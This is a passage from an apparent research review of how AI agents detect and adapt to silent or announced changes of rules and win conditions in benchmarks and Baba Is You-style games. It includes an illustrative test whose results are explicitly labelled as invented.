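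Singh and colleagues changed command-line tasks and recorded how far agents got afterward. Their system, AGNI, starts from a task that GPT-5.5 has solved, finds something the solution relied on, and breaks it. For example, if the solution saves a file in a certain folder, AGNI might make that folder read-only. It keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails and a revised one works. The agent isn't told about the change, so these are silent changes of means.

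On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 percent before the change to 53.4 percent after it. A judge model then read the runs on the changed tasks and noted which stages each agent reached. The table shows the results for two of the seven models.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
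| diagnosed its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok noticed the change equally often, so a failure to notice can't explain why Grok did so much worse. Most of the gap arose because Grok more often recognized that something was wrong without finding out what it was. The comparison favors GPT-5.5, because AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once, and the judge was based on the same model. But Grok's drop from 80.0 to 55.3 percent doesn't depend on that comparison.

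A changed win condition may be harder to notice than a read-only folder, because an agent gets an error when it tries to write to the folder but no message when it walks to a flag that no longer wins. The 80 percent figure is therefore probably too high for silent goal changes.

Whether an agent notices a change also depends on how the harness presents the game. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which the agent draws a path from a start cell to a goal cell on a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths count, and after a wrong attempt the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The score covers the first five levels of each game. An agent gets full marks for a level if it needs about as many actions as people did, a quarter if it needs twice as many, and nothing if it fails.

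The harness normally describes the board in text. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text with a raw 64 × 64 grid of pixels, Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same (30.3, down from 30.6), but Kimi K3 fell from 24.6 to 8.7 and Qwen3.8-27B from 6.4 to 1.0. The rules were the same in both versions, so the weaker models lost points because they couldn't read the board well. GPT-4o's imaginary ball in the Baba Is You distractor test was a similar error.

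Agents also need memory to notice a silent change, because they have to compare what happens now with what happened before. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an agent has to remember what it has learned about each game. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Lost memory can look like a failure to follow the rule, as with the Baba Is You harness that discarded reasoning between calls.

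### Noticing a change without working out the new rule

If an agent's main problem is working out the rule, telling it the rule should fix most of its failures. For each of eight games, Ning and colleagues wrote a "rule card" that plainly stated the win condition and how the game works. For comparison, they gave the agents a text of the same length with general advice, such as to test one thing at a time, but no rules. Both texts explained the controls. In each condition, each model played each game five times, for a total of 40 runs.

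| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card | Runs that cleared all five levels, advice → card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 30 → 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 34 → 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after reinforcement learning | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 8 → 31 |

The card raised Opus 5's score to almost the maximum, 34.1 points higher than with general advice, so Opus 5 could follow the rules once it knew them. Without the card, it still cleared all five levels in 34 of 40 runs, so it usually learned enough about the rules to win. Much of the gain came from skipping the exploratory moves it otherwise needed, which suggests that its difficulty was largely that it discovered the rules slowly.

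The card also combines the win condition with the mechanics, so the experiment can't show which the models had been missing. Putting them on separate cards would show this. The rules never change within a game, so the agents had no old rule to give up.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison for changed tasks by adding a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to deal with it. On average, this recovered 71.7 percent of the performance the models had lost. However, the agents knew about the change from the start, so they never had to abandon a strategy that had been working. The result shows that they could plan around a known obstacle, but it may overstate how well they would do if they learned of it halfway through.

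#### Drawing the wrong conclusion from a failure

Some agents respond to a failure by adopting a rule that is far too broad. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The agents played each game five or ten times in a row so they could learn from experience.

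In a game about combining gems, Opus 5 tried once to combine two third-tier gems, failed, and concluded, "never combine tier-3 gems." It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, although the best possible score was 791. If a rule changed in such a game, this agent might never try the combination that would reveal the change.

GPT-5 Mini drew a different kind of wrong conclusion in a game about guessing a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts. The menu changes from one episode to the next, but in three of the first five episodes the model served the first dish on the menu at every banquet. The king had accepted some of these dishes and rejected others. The model's notes said its policy was to always choose the same menu position, so it had been tracking position, which had no bearing on the result. Kimi K3 instead compared the accepted dishes, worked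 out that sourness and temperature didn't matter, and then tested saltiness.

Training can improve this kind of diagnosis. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary command-line tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed ones, so it had learned little about what to do when a solution stops working. When half of the training tasks contained a change, its success rate on changed tasks rose to between 27.6 and 29.5 percent. That rate reached 37.9 percent when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

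#### Inferring a goal that nobody has stated

The best current agents can infer an unstated win condition in at least some games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are for and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, its best score was 99.9 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 percent with a harness that also preserves this reasoning.

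The difference between the harnesses was even larger at the low reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98.0 percent with the other.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit for the high score. The second harness gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and doesn't supply any knowledge of the games. The lower score still matters for testing goal tracking, since it shows how often even a very capable agent can fail when it has to rebuild its understanding from notes. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so small differences between the published figures deserve little weight.

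Astra kept track of a game by writing short symbolic notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a separate program for a maze game to check its predictions against what happened.

A program like that would quickly detect a change in a game's mechanics, because its prediction would fail as soon as a door that should open stayed shut. A silent change of win condition is harder to detect, because every move still has its expected effect until the agent reaches the old goal and the game doesn't end. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, since its games have fixed mechanics and goals. The results show that Astra can find a goal, but not how readily it would abandon one that no longer wins the game.

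Astra also did less well on the 17 private games in *WITNESS*. It solved 23 percent of the available levels, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 24 percent. Each game has 20 levels and a run ends at the first unsolved one, so one hard level can keep an agent from trying the rest. Even so, a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that these models can work out any hidden rule.

### Knowing the rule without acting on it

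Qwen3.8-27B gained almost nothing from the rule card, so ignorance of the rules can't have been its only problem. It usually failed to turn the text into a valid path. The settings may have contributed, because Ning and colleagues switched off the model's extended thinking and limited the length of its answers.

After reinforcement learning on other games, without rule cards, the same model gained 27.5 points from the card. With the card, it cleared all five levels in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 8 with general advice. The original failure therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit of a model that size. Four of the eight games combined rules from the training games in new ways, which probably made their cards easier to use. The trained model might have done better still with a longer limit on its answers. In 57 percent of its turns with the card, it gave no plan, often because it had used up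 its tokens thinking about the rules, and the harness then made a random move.

A stronger model can also state a rule correctly but plan badly. In one *Learn2Play Bench* game, the player assigns rooms to the guests of a haunted inn. Opus 5 had worked out that actors must not stay next to scholars and that guests with lanterns must not have a room with a mirror. It gave each arriving guest a room that was safe at the time, but then had no safe room for the last actor. It then wrote, "I need to reserve buffer positions proactively", and kept rooms free for the guests who were hardest to place.

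Opus 5's score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests were different the second time, so the new plan is better evidence than the score. Researchers who had seen only the first score might have concluded that Opus 5 hadn't learned the rules, but its notes show that it had.

Despite this mistake, Opus 5 isn't a poor learner by ordinary human standards. Its best scores over the 20 games averaged 74.5 percent of each game's reference score, while the college students recruited by Li and colleagues averaged 43.6 percent. The top human scores averaged 84.3 percent, but this is a very demanding comparison because it uses only the best of the 21 to 30 players in each game, chosen after the fact.

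Agents can also act out of habit despite having stated a better option. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight language models learn simple video games from scratch and compared them with 32 people. After winning a level, some models replayed the same route on the next attempt, even when their own reasoning had identified a shorter one. For example, a model that had touched the locked door before fetching the key would go to the door first again. People took a median of 32 steps to repeat a win, and the models took between 45 and 88.

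The old route still won, so repeating it was wasteful but not wrong. Still, the repetition shows that a model can describe a game correctly and fail to act on that description. In a worse case, from Liu and colleagues' household test, a model restated its new task correctly and then carried out the old move. In the video games, the habit was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it may matter less for the strongest current agents.

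### Following an instruction that names the old goal

An agent may know that the win condition has changed and still believe that its job is to reach the flag. Whether it is right depends on what it was told. Suppose FLAG IS WIN becomes ROCK IS WIN during play. Walking to the flag is still correct if the user said "Reach the flag", but it is an error if the user said "Win the game" and the agent has had a chance to learn of the change.

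Many natural instructions fall between the two. "Reach the flag to win" names both an object and a purpose, and after the change the object no longer serves the purpose. "Reach the winning object" could mean the object that was winning when the user spoke, or whichever object wins now. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. "She wants to meet the president" has the same ambiguity, because she may want to meet a particular person or whoever holds the office.

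An agent might also prefer its original instruction because of how it was trained. Developers want agents to ignore commands that appear in web pages or files, since an attacker may have put them there. An agent trained to do this could be just as suspicious of a new sentence on the board. In Baba Is You this would be a mistake, because the sentences on the board are the rules of the game. A clearer display wouldn't correct it, because the agent would have read the sentence but misjudged its authority.

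None of the tests described so far compares an instruction to win with an instruction to reach a particular object. Running the same change under both instructions would fill this gap. When the winning object changes from the flag to the rock, an agent that goes to the rock when told to win and to the flag when told to reach the flag has tracked the change and followed its instructions both times. If it goes to the flag in both cases, the wording of the instruction doesn't explain why it failed to go to the rock when told to win.

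### An illustration of a test that separates the four

The following test is an illustration, and all its results are invented. It takes place on a grid of 11 columns and 5 rows, with Baba (B), a flag (F), a rock (R), a tree (T) and a short wall (W):

```
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . W . . .
R . B . . . . W . . F
. . . . . . . W . . .
T . . . . . . . . . .
```

The starting rules are BABA IS YOU, FLAG IS WIN and TREE IS STOP. No rule mentions the wall, so Baba can walk through it. The harness prints the rules above the grid, where the player can't push them, and accepts one move at a time. An agent heading for the flag is in the sixth column after three moves, exactly five steps from both the flag and the rock. At that point, the harness does one of four things:

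- **No change.** The rules stay the same.
- **Irrelevant change.** TREE IS STOP becomes TREE IS PUSH, which affects nothing on the way to the flag.
- **Change of means.** WALL IS STOP appears. The flag still wins, but Baba has to walk around the wall.
- **Change of win condition.** FLAG IS WIN becomes ROCK IS WIN.

The experimenter then counts how many of the next five moves shorten the open route to the flag or keep Baba on it. A perfect agent told to win makes five such moves in each of the first three conditions and none in the last.

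After the first new display, the experimenter also copies the session and asks the agent in the copy, "Which object does Baba have to reach to win?" The question is asked only in the copy so that it can't remind the agent of the rule in the real run. The experimenter asks it in every condition so that it doesn't suggest a change.

#### Results after an announced change

In a hypothetical example, four agents each play 20 runs per condition with the instruction "Win the game". The table shows the average number of moves toward the flag, out of five, and how many times the agent named the rock after the win condition changed.

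| Invented agent | No change | Irrelevant change | Change of means | Change of win condition | Named the rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 1 of 20 |
| Birch | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 20 of 20 |
| Cedar | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 9 of 20 |
| Elm | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 19 of 20 |

Ash missed the new rule. It walked on to the flag and nearly always described reaching the flag as still the way to win. When the means changed, it walked into the wall before going around it, which fits this explanation.

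Birch tracked the win condition. It turned around when the goal moved and kept going to the flag when only the tree or wall changed.

Cedar's scores show why the irrelevant change is necessary. Its average fell from 5.0 to 2.4 when the win condition changed and about as far when the tree became pushable, so Cedar seems to do worse whenever the list of rules changes. Without the second result, the first would look like partial success. The differences between its three low scores are too small to interpret, since an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.56 if Baba walks all the way to the flag in half of the runs and away from it in the other half.

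Elm named the rock but still walked to the flag. Poor planning can't explain this, since Elm found its way around the wall and the path to the rock was clear. Elm may know the rule and follow its habit anyway, or it may not have looked at the list of rules until it was asked. The experimenter can tell these apart by letting the copied session continue after the answer. If Elm now turns around, it hadn't been checking the rules, but if it still walks to the flag, its knowledge isn't controlling its moves.

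For the same reason, a wrong answer to the question is more informative than a right one. An agent that names the flag while ROCK IS WIN is on the screen has almost certainly missed the change, whereas one that names the rock may have noticed it only when asked.

Suppose the experimenter repeats the last condition with the instruction "Reach the flag", and Birch's average rises from 0.2 to 4.9. Birch follows its instructions both times. An experimenter who had used only "Reach the flag" would have found Birch and Ash almost identical and might have concluded that neither could track a win condition. Birch's answer to the question would have been the only sign that they differed.

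#### Results after a silent change

In the silent version, the harness prints the rules once at the start, then shows only the grid. The change to the tree has no visible effect unless Baba walks over to it, so this condition duplicates the one without a change. When the win condition moves to the rock, the agent can't tell that it has moved until it reaches the flag and the game continues, so the count covers the five moves after that.

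Suppose Birch averages 0.3 moves toward the flag in this period, and in the copied sessions it reports in 19 of 20 runs that the flag no longer wins but names the rock as the new goal in only 9. Baba has already crossed the wall without winning, which leaves only the rock and the tree, and guessing between them would give the right answer in about 10 of 20 runs. Birch has detected the change and abandoned the old goal but hasn't identified the new one. It needs to search, so its first trip to the tree shouldn't count as a failure.

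Baba needs ten moves to get from the flag to the rock, so a limit of 12 leaves no time to visit the tree first. Suppose Birch wins 10 of 20 runs within that limit. The experimenter could then borrow the idea of the rule card and do a second set of runs in which the harness prints ROCK IS WIN as soon as Baba reaches the flag and fails to win. If Birch now wins all 20, its only difficulty was finding the rule. If it still wins about 10, it has trouble acting on a rule it has been given.

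### Changes of goal between levels

Botos and colleagues write that their set of games lacks rule changes during a session, and that later levels add rules but never contradict earlier ones. They recommend adding games in which a safe object becomes deadly or a rule about collecting things reverses, to test whether players revise a belief that the game now contradicts.

They describe three games that seem to come closer to this than they acknowledge, because the win condition changes between levels. The models had to win each level twice in a row before moving on, so they had already succeeded with the old strategy when the goal changed without notice. The published replays and reasoning could therefore show whether a model started the new level by pursuing the old goal.

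Two of the three games would make poor tests. In *Avoid George*, the player first wins by keeping at least one citizen calm, and later by making all the annoyed citizens disappear. Giving candy to annoyed citizens is the right move under both win conditions. In *Helper*, the player first wins by getting food to other characters, and later by eating it, but only after delivering it, so the opening moves are the same.

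*Plaque Attack* is more promising. At first the player must shoot the burgers and hotdogs attacking a row of teeth, but some later levels are won by destroying gold fillings instead. A player who then keeps shooting only the food is following the old goal, unless the food is about to reach the teeth and end the game. However, this was one of the hardest games for every kind of agent, so few runs may have got far enough to be useful. The new levels also change the layout and add dangers, which may be why a model does badly in them.
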